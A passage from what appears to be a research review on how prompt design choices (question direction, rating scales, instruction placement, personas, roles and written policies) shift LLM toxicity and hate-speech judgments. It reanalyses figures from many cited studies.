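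Qwen 2.5 14B is the oddest case, since the much smaller model in the same family contradicts itself on only 5.7% of the comments. A preference for "yes" or "no" cannot explain the 14B model's contradictions, because they go in both directions. Given its overall bias of −3.5 points, at least a tenth of the toxicity comments must have received two "yes" answers and at least a third two "no" answers. A model that often overlooked the "non-" would produce this mixture, because it would answer "yes" twice for toxic comments and "no" twice for harmless ones. If so, the model is misreading the question, and plainer wording might fix the problem.

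Some contradictions may also be defensible. A model might reasonably answer "no" both when asked whether a rude but tolerable comment is toxic and when asked whether it is "non-toxic", especially if the prompt defines neither term. Two "yes" answers are harder to defend, and models can give poor reasons for them. In the task about prohibited goals, GPT-5 answered "yes" to both versions of the question about a response that described a violent video game. It first found the response specific enough to help and then too generic to help.

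Random variation accounts for part of the inconsistency. Hwang and colleagues checked this only for GPT-5-mini, running it three times on identical prompts. Its answers disagreed on 0.8% of the items, compared with 3.2% for the reversed toxicity question. GPT-5's 2.1% inconsistency could be mostly noise, since it is lower than the 2.4% of flags that changed when Yue and Vance reran Claude Haiku 5.5 with the same prompt. This comparison is rough because the models and comments differed.

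### What a "yes" combines

Reversing a question can reveal a lean towards "yes" but not its cause. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, points out that "yes" is a word, an option in a particular position, and a verdict that affirms whatever the question proposes. Hwang and colleagues always offered "Yes or No" in that order, so their measure of acquiescence bias combines the effects of all three.

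Huang separated these effects by having ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models judge moral dilemmas in 1.35 million trials. The trials varied the direction of the question ("approve" or "oppose"), the order of the options and the labels, with some using neutral labels such as A and B instead of yes and no. Huang measured each effect on a scale from −1 to 1.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, with extended reasoning turned off, had a total pull of −0.91, close to the maximum. Of this, −0.70 was a pull towards the word "no" and −0.21 was a pull towards the option printed last. GPT-5.6 Luna looked almost unbiased in the ordinary yes/no test, at −0.08, but with neutral labels it had a pull of +0.42 towards affirming the proposition. A pull away from the word "yes" presumably hid this in the ordinary test.

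The effects were largest on dilemmas where the model didn't clearly favor one answer, and almost disappeared where it did. Toxicity ratings probably follow the same pattern, so wording would change the rating of an obvious slur very little and the rating of a comment like the one about the cycle lane much more. The effect sizes won't carry over to toxicity ratings, because dilemmas are hard by design and many comments are easy to rate.

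### Number scales and answer categories

An instruction can ask for a number instead of "yes" or "no". *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) compared four number scales on ten current models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The models rated 521 sentences that another model, Grok 4.1, had written at various levels of toxicity. Fifteen people had also rated each sentence from 1 to 7. The definition of toxicity covered rude, disrespectful, offensive or discriminatory language, but left out the usual condition about making people leave a discussion.

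The researchers converted all the models' ratings to the 1–7 scale and compared them with the human averages:

| Scale in the prompt | Average bias, ignoring direction | Average error per sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 0.13 | 0.61 |
| −3 to 3 | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.11 | 0.54 |

Changing only the scale moved a model's average rating by a mean of 0.19 points and a maximum of 0.93. Most of this comes from the −3 to 3 scale. Without it, the mean difference falls to 0.07 points and the maximum to 0.29.

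Vaugrante and Hagendorff think that models treat the zero on this scale as "neutral", although it is the midpoint between harmless and very toxic. A harmless sentence rated 0 for this reason becomes a 4 on the 1–7 scale instead of a 1. This mistake in about one sentence in ten would be enough to produce the average overrating of 0.31 points. Longer prompts that explained the scale reduced the problem.

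It is less clear which ordinary scale is best. The two finer scales did slightly better here, but *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which covered six sets of evaluation tasks, found the closest agreement with people on a 0–5 scale and the weakest on a 0–10 scale. Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested neither of those scales. The choice of prompt and scale can also change which model looks best. In their twelve combinations for toxicity, GLM-5.3 ranked first in four and ninth in two.

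Verbal categories have their own problems. Li and colleagues' large effect from new answer labels suggests as much, and Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, show one way to examine them. Nine LLMs answered ten questions about each comment in a hate speech collection, from whether it was respectful to whether it called for genocide. The researchers analysed the answers with a Rasch model, a statistical model from educational and psychological testing:

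log(pₖ / pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − α − τₖ

The left side is the log-odds that a rater chooses answer k over the next milder answer. It rises with θ, the hatefulness of the comment, and falls with δ, the difficulty of the question; α, the rater's threshold; and τₖ, the added difficulty of choosing that answer. A model can therefore answer "agree" to one question and "disagree" to another about the same comment without changing its standards, because the second question has a higher δ.

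Each step up the answer scale should require more than the one before, as "strongly agree" should require more than "agree". This generally did not hold for the questions on dehumanisation, violence and genocide. Yet the models agreed closely with one another about violence (0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement), so agreement between models is no evidence that the steps of a scale work as intended. People had trouble with the steps too, and the collection's creators had already merged the five answers about genocide into two.

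### Scores, explanations and length in older models

An earlier experiment, *Prompt Design Matters for Computational Social Science Tasks but in Unpredictable Ways* (Atreja, Ashkinaze and colleagues, 2024), varied several of these choices together. The researchers wrote 16 versions of a toxicity prompt by combining four choices: whether it included a definition, whether it asked for a label or a score, whether it asked for an explanation, and whether it was standard length or short. They tested the prompts on 3,480 social media comments, using ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), Google's PaLM 2 and the small open model Falcon-7B. They did the same for sentiment, the stance of replies to rumours and the framing of news headlines, and collected 362,928 labels in all.

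| Change to the toxicity prompt | ChatGPT accuracy | PaLM 2 accuracy | Falcon-7B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label → score | 74% → 69% | 85% → 79% | 18% → 38% |
| Standard → short | 73% → 69% | 85% → 78% | 32% → 24% |
| No explanation → explanation | 71% → 71% | 83% → 81% | 32% → 23% |

Definitions helped only ChatGPT, but accuracy is a weak measure here because crowd raters had called just 17% of the comments toxic. A program that never flagged anything would have been right 83% of the time, which is higher than ChatGPT's accuracy in every row. Falcon's 18% accuracy is about what it would have scored by calling every comment toxic. Its apparent improvement with scores may only mean that it flagged fewer comments.

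On the toxicity task, the prompt hardly affected compliance, the share of answers in the requested form. Compliance was above 99% for ChatGPT and PaLM 2 and around 87–88% for Falcon. On the rumour task, which has four possible labels, Falcon complied 72% of the time when asked for a label and 17% when asked for a score.

The distribution of labels changed more. Falcon labeled 78% of the comments toxic when no explanation was requested and 92% when one was. In the sentiment task, asking for an explanation raised ChatGPT's share of "neutral" labels from 20% to 54%. The request itself must have changed the labels, since better reasoning is an unlikely cause. The standard prompts required the answer on the first line and the explanation on the second, so the model wrote the explanation too late for it to affect the answer.

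The later tests of reversed questions and number scales both support the earlier finding that a prompt's effect depends on the model. But the advice to avoid numerical scores looks out of date, since the models Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested did well on the 0–1 and 0–100 scales.

Their results also confirm that a prompt can change the kind of errors a model makes without changing its accuracy much. In a separate task, the same ten models checked answers to difficult exam questions. Accuracy was 96.6% with the shortest prompts and 96.0% with the longest. But the longer prompts made the models stricter, so they accepted fewer wrong answers (about 250, down from 330) and rejected more right ones (about 225, up from 75).

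### The order and place of the instructions

Moving instructions can change a model's verdict even when their wording stays the same. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They asked four models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen 2.5 72B) to judge whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault. The models could also decline to give a verdict.

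Most of the study is about changes to the stories. The cleanest evidence on changes to the instructions alone comes from 100 unaltered posts. The models normally gave a verdict and then an explanation. The researchers reversed that order, moved the instructions to the system message (a separate field for standing instructions), or removed the instructions and let the model respond freely.

| Change | Verdicts that changed | Range across the four models |
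|---|---|---|
| Explanation before verdict | 22.8% | 13–30% |
| Instructions in the system message | 22.5% | 11–39% |
| No instructions or fixed answers | 55.0% | 47–69% |

For comparison, the models' verdicts changed on 8.3% of the posts in the full collection when the researchers repeated the normal prompt. More than half of the verdicts in that collection blamed the other party, and those were the most stable. The 100 posts contain equal numbers of four kinds of verdict, so they include a smaller share of these stable cases, and repeating the normal prompt would probably change more than 8.3% of their verdicts.

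The third row needs more caution. A separate model had to turn the free responses into verdicts, and two people who did the same job for a sample agreed on only 66% of them. Still, the share of verdicts against the narrator fell from 38% to 9%, a drop too large to be explained by this step alone. Models often blamed the narrator when they had to choose a culprit. When they could respond freely, they mostly offered support and advice, and they gave no verdict in 21% of cases.

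Like a toxicity rating, a moral verdict judges someone's conduct from a text. Reasonable people disagree about both, and both are least stable in borderline cases. But the Reddit posts are long, one-sided accounts, and the models chose among five verdicts, which gave them more ways to change an answer than a two-way choice would. Across all the changes to the instructions, only about half of the changed verdicts altered whether the narrator was to blame. If that held for the first two rows of the table, a two-way verdict would have changed in roughly 12% of cases. The study supports keeping the order and place of instructions fixed when rating toxicity, but its figures are a poor guide to how many ratings would otherwise change.

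### Threshold, bias or noise

Suppose a site rewords the question it asks a model, and the share of flagged comments rises from 30% to 40%. The new wording may have lowered the model's threshold for toxicity, or it may have made the model more inclined to answer "yes". If the question is "Is this toxic?", these two effects can't be distinguished, because answering "yes" always means rating the comment toxic. If the sample is small, the rise may also be noise.

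A reversed version of each question can. Let F be the share of comments flagged by the direct question, where "yes" means toxic, and G the share flagged by the reversed question, where "no" means toxic. Then (F + G)/2 measures how readily the model flags comments, and (F − G)/2 measures its lean towards "yes". The second quantity is the same as the acquiescence bias defined earlier. In an invented example:

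| | F (direct) | G (reversed) | Readiness to flag | Lean towards "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old wording | 30% | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| New wording, lower threshold | 40% | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| New wording, lean towards "yes" | 40% | 20% | 30% | +10 points |
| New wording, noise only | 30% | 30% | 30% | 0 |

If noise is the only effect, individual labels still change, but no more often than when the same question is rerun unchanged. Both versions of the question therefore need a rerun. A real change of wording may combine all three effects.

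With reference labels, the site can also calculate d′ and c for each question to check whether a change in how readily the model flags reflects a change of threshold. If d′ falls sharply only for the reversed question, the model is probably misreading the negation, as Qwen 2.5 14B may have done. Hwang and colleagues report contradictions but not how well each version matched the reference labels, so their results don't show whether asking about "toxic" or "non-toxic" works better.

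## Roles and perspectives given to the rater

Many rating prompts, including those of Hwang and colleagues and of Yue and Vance, start by telling the model who it is. A job title is easy to confuse with an instruction to be kind or to judge as a particular person would.

| Instruction | Example | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Role | "You are a content moderator." | A job, with no stated attitude or viewpoint |
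| Attitude | "Be kind." | A way of treating people |
| Perspective | "Judge this comment as a Black woman would." | The viewpoint of a person or group |

Real prompts often mix these three. Even the neutral prompt of Fidone and colleagues, for example, assigns a role. Only a change of perspective is a good reason for a rating to change, because different groups of people judge some comments differently.

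Researchers can also prompt a model for a perspective by telling it to impersonate someone ("Imagine you are a woman reading this. Is it toxic?") or to estimate a group's view from outside ("What share of women would call this toxic?"). Most experiments use impersonation, with a short description of the person, called a persona.

### Sympathy for the writer or the target

Empathy can lower or raise a toxicity rating, depending on whom the model sympathises with. In the cycle-lane example, the model may see someone tired of being misread if it sympathises with the writer, or a public put-down if it sympathises with the person addressed. Even the instruction "treat every writer with empathy" doesn't settle whom to sympathise with, since the person addressed writes comments too.

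This is a hypothesis, since no published experiment appears to have compared a model's toxicity ratings when it is told to sympathise with a comment's author and when it is told to sympathise with the target. If it is right, kind wording should lower ratings most reliably for comments without a target, such as swearing about the weather, because the author is the only person to sympathise with. For insults, kind wording could raise or lower ratings, so the mean shift might be near zero while the flip rate is high.

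The closest study of viewpoints, *A Matter of Perspective(s)* (Aoyagui, Stemmler and colleagues, 2025), looked at sexism. The researchers collected 101 ambiguous scenarios from online forums and asked 104 people and several models whether each scenario was sexist, and why. They then recorded whether each answer considered the effect on the victim or the intentions of the accused.

| | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 3.1 8B |
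|---|---|---|---|---|
| Considered the victim | 15% | 84% | 82% | 95% |
| Considered the accused person's intentions | 28% | 34% | 43% | 41% |
| Verdict "sexist" | 53% | 52% | 56% | 63% |
| Verdict "not sexist" | 38% | 9% | 12% | 9% |
| Verdict "depends" | 6% | 32% | 22% | 26% |

GPT-3.5 considered the victim more than five times as often as people did, but answered "sexist" about equally often. Considering the victim can also support a verdict of "not sexist", when the answer concludes that no harm was done. The models answered "not sexist" much less often than people, but they mostly answered "depends" instead. Their answers were probably also longer, which leaves more room to mention everyone involved. The researchers didn't tell the models whose side to consider, so the study can't show what effect such an instruction would have.

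*Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence on empathetic dispositions. It uses the Myers–Briggs Type Indicator, a popular questionnaire with limited scientific validity that sorts people into 16 personality types. One of its dimensions separates "Feeling" types from the more analytical "Thinking" types. In a survey, 293 students and university staff judged whether 20 tweets were hate speech. All five types that flagged more than 60% of the tweets were Feeling types, but another Feeling type flagged fewer than half. The figures for single types are imprecise because each type had only about 18 people on average.

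The researchers then gave the 16 types to four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The prompt said "You are", followed by the type and its official description, and asked for a yes or no answer on whether a text was hate speech. On about 20,000 tweets, Thinking personas made all four models lean more towards "yes" than Feeling personas did, the reverse of the survey result.

The study did not measure sympathy, so it cannot show that Feeling people sympathise with the targets of abuse while models playing Feeling types sympathise with the abusers. The persona descriptions also cover far more than empathy. Qwen 2.5 7B gave opposite labels to 63% of the tweets when playing ENFP and ESFP, two Feeling personas that differ in only one dimension. As ESFP it leaned towards "yes" on every tweet, and as ENFP it leaned slightly towards "no".

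Some of the apparent differences in accuracy are differences in strictness. One of the datasets contains only texts that raters from five countries had all called hateful, so the only possible mistake is a failure to flag. Thinking and Judging personas made particularly few mistakes on this dataset with Qwen and Llama, as one would expect if they call texts hateful more readily. In the large tweet collection, the original labels mark most texts as offensive but not hateful, so the same readiness produces errors.

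### One-line personas

Fröhling, Demartini and Assenmacher (2024), in *Personas with Attitudes*, tested whether personas make toxicity labels more varied. They drew 1,000 one-line persona descriptions from a public collection generated by a language model. They then asked two small open models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2 7B, to take on each persona's perspective and answer TRUE or FALSE to whether each of 571 posts seemed "toxic/hateful/disrespectful to you". Six people had rated each post. For comparison, the researchers ran the same prompt 1,000 times without a persona.

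Agreement with the human labels varied far more between personas than between reruns of the same persona. With Mistral, most personas lowered agreement compared with the plain prompt, while with Qwen2 the typical persona raised it slightly. Thirty personas, chosen from among the best, middling and worst performers, were also run 30 times each. Their order barely changed, so the differences were not random noise.

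A persona's effect on ratings can be repeatable but still arbitrary. "A resourceful scavenger who believes Carl is taking up valuable supplies" was among the 30 worst personas for Mistral and among the 30 best for Qwen2. A parent worried about a child's digestion was among the best for Mistral and among the worst for Qwen2. Neither description has any obvious connection with toxicity. Adding more personas to a majority vote, up to 100, did not bring it closer to the human labels.

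In a second experiment, the researchers added the word "black" or "conservative" to persona descriptions that mentioned neither ethnicity nor politics. The models then rated posts on a scale from 1 to 5. Based on an earlier study of human raters, the researchers expected Black personas to give lower ratings to posts in African American English and higher ratings to anti-Black posts.

| Posts | Model | Mean, Black personas | Mean, conservative personas |
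|---|---|---|---|
| African American English | Qwen2 | 3.39 | 3.43 |
| African American English | Mistral | 2.67 | 2.76 |
| Anti-Black | Qwen2 | 4.69 | 4.61 |
| Anti-Black | Mistral | 4.51 | 4.58 |

All the differences are below a tenth of a point, and the last one goes in the wrong direction. Only Qwen2's shifts on anti-Black posts were statistically significant. Ratings of a few individual posts changed much more. Qwen2 rated a friendly greeting containing a reclaimed racial slur 2.31 points lower with Black personas than with conservative ones, and human raters had differed over such posts in the same way.

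### The bare moderator role

None of these experiments isolates the role of moderator. The closest is one of Fröhling and colleagues' personas, "a laissez-faire community moderator who values open dialogue and minimum intervention", which was among the 30 best of 1,000 for both models. This could be chance, since about one persona (30 × 30 / 1,000 = 0.9) would be expected to make both lists even if the two rankings were unrelated. The description also includes a permissive standard, so any effect could not be attributed to the role alone.

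Roles seem to do little to improve answers to factual questions. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues, 2025) cites a test of 162 roles in four model families that found no improvement over prompts without a role. But, as with the multiple-choice tests of tone, questions with one right answer can't show whether a role makes a toxicity rater stricter or more lenient. A direct test could use the design suggested for tone to compare ratings from prompts with no role, with "You are a content moderator", and with another job title, to show whether the word "moderator" matters.

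### Political personas

Civelli and colleagues ran a much larger experiment on political viewpoints. They had six open models answer the Political Compass Test, a 62-item questionnaire, once for each of 200,000 personas. The test places each persona on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from authoritarian to libertarian. For each model, they picked 100 personas from each of the four corners and had the model label the same material while playing each one. The three text models judged whether each of 10,000 posts was hate speech.

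Adding a persona hardly changed average accuracy. Qwen 2.5 32B scored 80.8% without one and 81.3% with one. But judging by the published rates, only about 22% of the posts were hateful, so flagging nothing would have scored about 78%.

The flags themselves shifted more. The same published rates are enough to calculate d′ and c for the authoritarian right and the libertarian left, the two corners that differed most consistently. Each cell lists the figure for the authoritarian right first.

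| Model | Posts flagged | Hateful posts caught | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.9% → 31.3% | 68.7% → 72.0% | 1.41 → 1.42 | 0.22 → 0.13 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 29.1% → 32.5% | 74.2% → 79.6% | 1.62 → 1.69 | 0.16 → 0.02 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 31.5% → 36.7% | 73.8% → 83.5% | 1.49 → 1.69 | 0.11 → −0.13 |

All three models had a lower threshold for labeling a post hateful when given libertarian-left personas. The two smaller models barely changed in how well they told hateful posts from the rest, so almost the whole effect was greater strictness. Llama 3.1 70B also became somewhat better at telling them apart, which a change of threshold alone would not produce. These results are averages over 100 extreme personas per corner of the political compass, and ordinary political descriptions would presumably have smaller effects.

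Personas from the same corner agreed with each other more than with personas from other corners, especially in larger models. On 688 posts attacking political groups, personas also tended to defend their own side and play down harm to the other. A site that used such personas could therefore treat the two sides unequally even if its overall accuracy stayed the same.

An earlier study, *The Impact of Persona-based Political Perspectives on Hateful Content Detection* (2025), found no correlation between a persona's political position and its labels for memes. Civelli and colleagues point out that it used only one model. Their own meme results are uneven. The small Qwen 2.5-VL 7B, which reads images as well as text, fell from 63.8% to 57.3% accuracy with personas because it flagged only 3% to 6% of memes, depending on the corner. This is hard to reconcile with their summary that personas have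 little effect on performance.

### Demographic personas, value profiles and combined prompts

A persona might be more useful if the aim is to predict what a particular group thinks, and researchers then compare the model with members of that group. Atil, Passonneau and Mehrabi (2026), in *Robust Persona-Aware Toxicity Detection with Prompt Optimization and Learned Ensembling*, did this for eight combinations of gender and race, such as "Asian man" and "Black woman". They used social media posts with offensiveness labels from people in each group, and eight models from the Llama and Qwen families. Four kinds of prompt competed:

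- The default prompt made the model a helpful assistant and an expert in linguistic analysis.
- The persona prompt told it to imagine being the persona and how it would feel about the text.
- The value profile replaced the persona with a description of the group's values. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote it from seven posts the group had found offensive and seven it had not.
- The optimised prompt started from the persona prompt, and GPT-4o rewrote it repeatedly to raise accuracy on 100 labelled examples.

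Across the 64 comparisons (eight models by eight groups), the persona prompt was significantly better than the default in 34 and worse in 7. The value profile was better in 42 and worse in 8, and the optimised prompt was better in 43 and worse in 5. The value profile and the optimised prompt were nearly equal when compared directly, with one better in 19 comparisons and the other in 18.

These wins may come more from a stricter standard for calling posts offensive than from insight into the groups. All the prompts included a definition based on whether a post "could be considered offensive to anyone", but the persona prompt added a question about how one person would feel. A post that could offend somebody may not offend that person, so the persona prompt should lead to fewer flags. Atil and colleagues found that models with persona prompts called posts inoffensive more often. This helps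 when the default prompt produces more flags than the group does, but hurts when the group flags many posts. Hispanic women called posts offensive most often (65%), and for them the value profile did worse than the default in six of the eight models.

The number of wins also depends on the amount of data. White women and white men each had about 32,000 examples, while Native men had 471, so the same small improvement could be statistically significant for the white groups but not for Native men.

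Atil and colleagues got the best results by feeding the yes-or-no answers from all four prompts into a support vector machine, a standard classifier that learns from labelled examples. This combination beat the default prompt in 58 of the 64 comparisons and never did worse. Four yes-or-no answers have only 16 possible patterns, so the classifier in effect learns which patterns should count as offensive for each group. It may learn, for instance, that one "yes" out of four is enough for Hispanic women. It learns this from labels by members of the group, so a site without such labels couldn't use the method.

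### Estimating what a group would say

In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would rate a comment as toxic or very toxic, rather than to impersonate a member of the group. They compared the models' estimates for 120 online comments with the percentage of real group members who had given those ratings. Each comment had been rated by about 54 women, about 54 men and 15 non-binary people.

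Asking a model to estimate a group's opinion differs most from asking it to impersonate a member when the group is divided. If 60% of women would call a comment toxic, an accurate estimate is "60%" every time. To match that figure by impersonation, the model has to say "yes" in 60% of runs, which requires it to imagine the right mix of women. At temperature zero it would probably say "yes" every time and make the group look unanimous. Amin and colleagues cite other work in which models described the spread of opinions more accurately than they reproduced it through impersonation.

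An estimate can be wrong in several ways, which the paper separates. If k raters each make an estimate and a researcher averages them, the expected squared error is

MSE = μ² + γV + (1 − γ)V/k

where μ is the average error (the bias), V is the variance of a single estimate around its average, and γ is the correlation between the raters' errors. More raters shrink only the last term. Models give nearly the same answer each time, so V is small and asking the same model again gains little. A model that is always 20 points too high has an error of 0.04 however often one asks it.

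In this test, a single model estimate was more accurate than a single person's estimate for all three groups. It was also about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own opinions, but an average of so few opinions is imprecise. On a comment that 60% of women find toxic, the average of k women's yes-or-no answers has an expected squared error of 0.24/k, so the average of three to five women would typically miss the true share by 22 to 28 percentage points.

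The researchers also varied the detail of the prompt in four steps:

| Level | What the prompt contains |
|---|---|
| L1 | The comment and the question about the percentage |
| L2 | L1 plus definitions of five kinds of toxic language, such as insults and threats |
| L3 | L2 plus definitions of five levels, from "very toxic" to "very healthy" |
| L4 | L3 plus three example comments with the group's actual percentages |

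For GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, adding detail to the prompt generally reduced the error in estimates for women, mainly because it shifted the bias, sometimes from one side of the true value to the other. But the most detailed prompt is not always the best. The three examples made GPT-5.1's estimates worse, perhaps because its answers stayed too close to the example percentages.

Reasoning before answering could also increase the error. The models' written reasoning shows that they often stopped estimating opinions and started applying a rule of their own, which Amin and colleagues call "criterion drift". For a comment that included the phrase "MEN ARE TRASH", Qwen3 32B reasoned that non-binary people were not the target and estimated that 42% of them would call it toxic, when the real figure was 89%. In these cases the drift lowered the estimates, which reduced the error for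 Qwen3 8B, which had been guessing too high, and increased it for models already guessing too low.

A model could score well on these measures without knowing anything about the groups, by guessing how toxic people in general find a comment. The researchers therefore checked whether the estimated differences between two groups matched the real differences across comments. For women and men, the correlation between estimated and real differences was 0.27 for people judging their own group and 0.34 for the best model, which was not a significant gap. For men and non-binary people, the correlation was 0.31 for human estimates but only 0.05 to 0.08 for several models, including GPT-5.1 with high reasoning effort. The real differences are uncertain because each comment had 15 non-binary raters, but the human estimates were compared with the same uncertain values and still correlated better.

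Narrower groups were mostly harder for the models to predict. In a second dataset about chatbot safety, errors grew in all 16 models as the group narrowed from college-educated people to college-educated women and then to college-educated Black and Latino women. The exception was young men with little formal education, whom several models predicted better than young people in general.

### Persona spread and human disagreement

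Several of these results show that personas make a model's labels vary. Reproducing human disagreement is harder, since the personas would have to disagree on the same comments as people, to the same extent and between the same groups.

Studies disagree on whether personas vary more or less than people do. Yuan and colleagues plotted the labelling patterns of their 16 personality types and found the human types close together and Qwen's personas widely scattered. They conclude that models exaggerate personality. However, each persona is a single rater, and if each human point is an average over many people, most individual differences have cancelled out and the comparison makes people look more alike than they are. Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Ghost Annotator*, cite two studies that found the opposite, that models with diverse personas give less varied answers than people.

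Fröhling and colleagues found that ratings varied more across personas than across reruns of the same model. This shows that the variation exceeds noise, but not that it matches how people differ. Personas may also have only a weak effect on opinion, since Civelli and colleagues cite a study in which personas often explained less than 10% of the variation in subjective labels.

Lai and colleagues offer a stricter check, although they applied it to models without personas. They count how often a model picks a label that none of the text's human raters chose. The larger models they tested were more confident in such labels than the smaller ones, so a model's confidence doesn't show that anyone shares its view. The count depends on how many people rated each text. In one of their datasets, about 32 people rated each message and together used 92% of the available labels, so a model had little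 chance of picking an unused one.

The main objection to personas is that a model may replace a group's views with a stereotype. Yuan and colleagues suggest that this is why their personas were scattered, since a description such as "caring, outgoing, and cooperative" may make a model more lenient than real people who fit it. A site that asked a model to speak for Black women could then act on a stereotype and present it as their opinion.

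Defenders can reply that a description sometimes draws on real knowledge. The word "black" led Qwen2 to treat a reclaimed slur as friendly, as human raters had suggested it should. Asking for a group's percentage also avoids treating one imagined member as representative of everyone. But an estimate can also rest on a stereotype, as the "MEN ARE TRASH" example shows. Amin and colleagues advise checks against real raters from each group.

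Such a check has to be done comment by comment. Suppose half of a group's members flag one comment and nobody flags another. Two members picked at random then disagree about the first comment half the time and never about the second, an average of 25%. A set of personas that never flagged the first comment and split evenly on the second would have the same average despite being wrong about both.

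## Strict and permissive standards in the instruction

The instruction "Remove anything disrespectful, whatever the writer meant" gives a moderator a rule for deciding whether a put-down is a violation. Phrases such as "Use your authority" and "As your system administrator" sound authoritative but don't contain a rule.

A site that bans all disrespect should hide the cycle-lane comment ("Did you even read this, or do you just like typing?"), and a site that bans only threats should leave it up. These two rules differ in more than strictness, because a threat is a different kind of comment from a put-down. Other rules differ only in strictness, as when one site removes only severe insults and another also removes mild ones.

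### How people apply a rule

A site that enforces a policy needs every rater to apply the same rule, an approach Röttger and colleagues call prescriptive annotation. Disagreement then means that a rater misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines have a gap, whereas in a survey of opinions, disagreement is part of the result.

In one experiment, only detailed guidelines raised agreement among raters. The task was deliberately hard, using posts on which earlier raters had split two to one. People given only a short definition of hate speech, which required it to be abusive and to target a protected group or its members, disagreed on much the same posts as people who gave their personal feelings. The experiment measured agreement, so it doesn't show whether the guidelines made anyone stricter.

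The type of question matters even when the rule is fixed. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, wrote a simple policy for an online forum. A comment breaks it if it is negative about a characteristic such as race or religion, if it is threatening, or if it uses obscene language. They took 2,000 comments from Civil Comments and had 20 people judge each one in each of two ways:

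- One group never saw the policy. They answered whether each of the three features was present, and the researchers counted a violation if any answer was yes.
- The other group read the policy, said whether the comment broke it, and then ticked the features that justified their answer.

The questions about features produced more violations than the other procedure, although the two should logically give the same result. The average difference was less than 8 percentage points for comments and 15 to 20 points in parallel experiments on school meals and pet dogs.

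Part of the gap may arise because three questions give a rater three chances to say yes. Someone who ticks each feature by mistake 3% of the time will wrongly mark about 9% of harmless comments as violations. But people who judged the policy also reported individual features less often, for 11 of the 12 features across the four settings the researchers tested. Telling the raters who answered the feature questions that the features would help to judge whether a comment was "respectful" did not close the gap.

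Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the accused the benefit of the doubt because a wrong verdict is more likely to harm someone than a wrong description. In signal detection terms, people who judge violations set a higher threshold than people who describe the content. The effect on any one comment is small. Only 3.5% of the comments showed a significant difference between the groups, and a test at the 5% level could produce that many by chance.

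The difference carries over to classifiers, which wrongly flagged more comments when trained on the answers about features than when trained on verdicts about the policy. Reference labels that record features may therefore make a rater look too lenient even when it judges violations much as people do.

### When a rule contradicts the model's default

A model applies a default standard even when the instruction states none. In *Alignment Inertia*, Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026) measured how often a written policy changes that default. They used two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and 500 Twitter posts from an existing collection, of which 150 were labelled hate speech, 200 merely offensive and 150 neither.

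Each model judged the posts under three prompts. All three gave it the role of content moderator and allowed only the answers REMOVE and ALLOW.

| Prompt | Standard |
|---|---|
| Baseline | None |
| Permissive | Remove only explicit dehumanisation based on characteristics such as race or religion; allow rude or vulgar posts, and slurs without dehumanising intent |
| Restrictive | Remove slurs, derogatory language and anything that could be considered offensive or disrespectful, regardless of intent; "When in doubt, remove" |

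The researchers ran the baseline first and then wrote one policy on either side of it. Their measure is the override success rate. If D is the set of posts on which the baseline decision conflicts with the direction of the new policy, then

override success rate = (posts in D whose decision changes) / (all posts in D).

For the permissive policy, D contains the posts that the model removed by default, and for the restrictive policy, the posts it allowed. The remaining posts can't show whether the policy had any effect, because the model's default decision already matches it. Llama removed 373 of the 500 posts (about 75%) by default, so only the other 127 can show whether it follows an instruction to remove posts.

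The published rates and group sizes imply these counts:

| Model | Policy | Posts in conflict | Decisions changed | Override success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Permissive | 373 | 190 | 50.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Restrictive | 127 | 61 | 48.0% |
| Mistral 7B | Permissive | 414 | 304 | 73.4% |
| Mistral 7B | Restrictive | 86 | 50 | 58.1% |

Barreto and colleagues call the share of unchanged decisions "alignment inertia" and attribute it to earlier training. The models also assigned high probabilities to the decisions they kept. For Llama, the average was 80% under the permissive policy and 88% under the restrictive one.

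However, many of the unchanged decisions were correct. The study's own key says what each policy requires for each type of post. Under the permissive policy, hate speech should still go. Under the restrictive policy, posts labelled as neither hateful nor offensive should still stay. Yet D includes both, because its definition depends only on what the model did by default. Separating the posts by what the key requires gives a very different picture:

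| Model and policy | Changed when the key required it | Changed when the key did not |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, permissive | 156 of 227 (69%) | 34 of 146 (23%) |
| Llama, restrictive | 24 of 28 (86%) | 37 of 99 (37%) |
| Mistral, permissive | 222 of 265 (84%) | 82 of 149 (55%) |
| Mistral, restrictive | 13 of 14 (93%) | 37 of 72 (51%) |

The models made most of the changes the key required, but they also made many it did not. A model that followed the key perfectly would have an override success rate of 22% (28 of 127) on Llama's restrictive test. Llama's rate was higher, at 48%, because it also removed 37 harmless posts.

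This also explains a result that the researchers call paradoxical. Llama's override success rate fell from 48.0% to 21.3% after they trained it further on examples labelled according to the restrictive policy. A model that followed the policy perfectly would score almost exactly 21.3%. The retrained model made 22 of the 28 changes that the key required and only 5 of the 99 that it did not require, so it applied the policy better than before.

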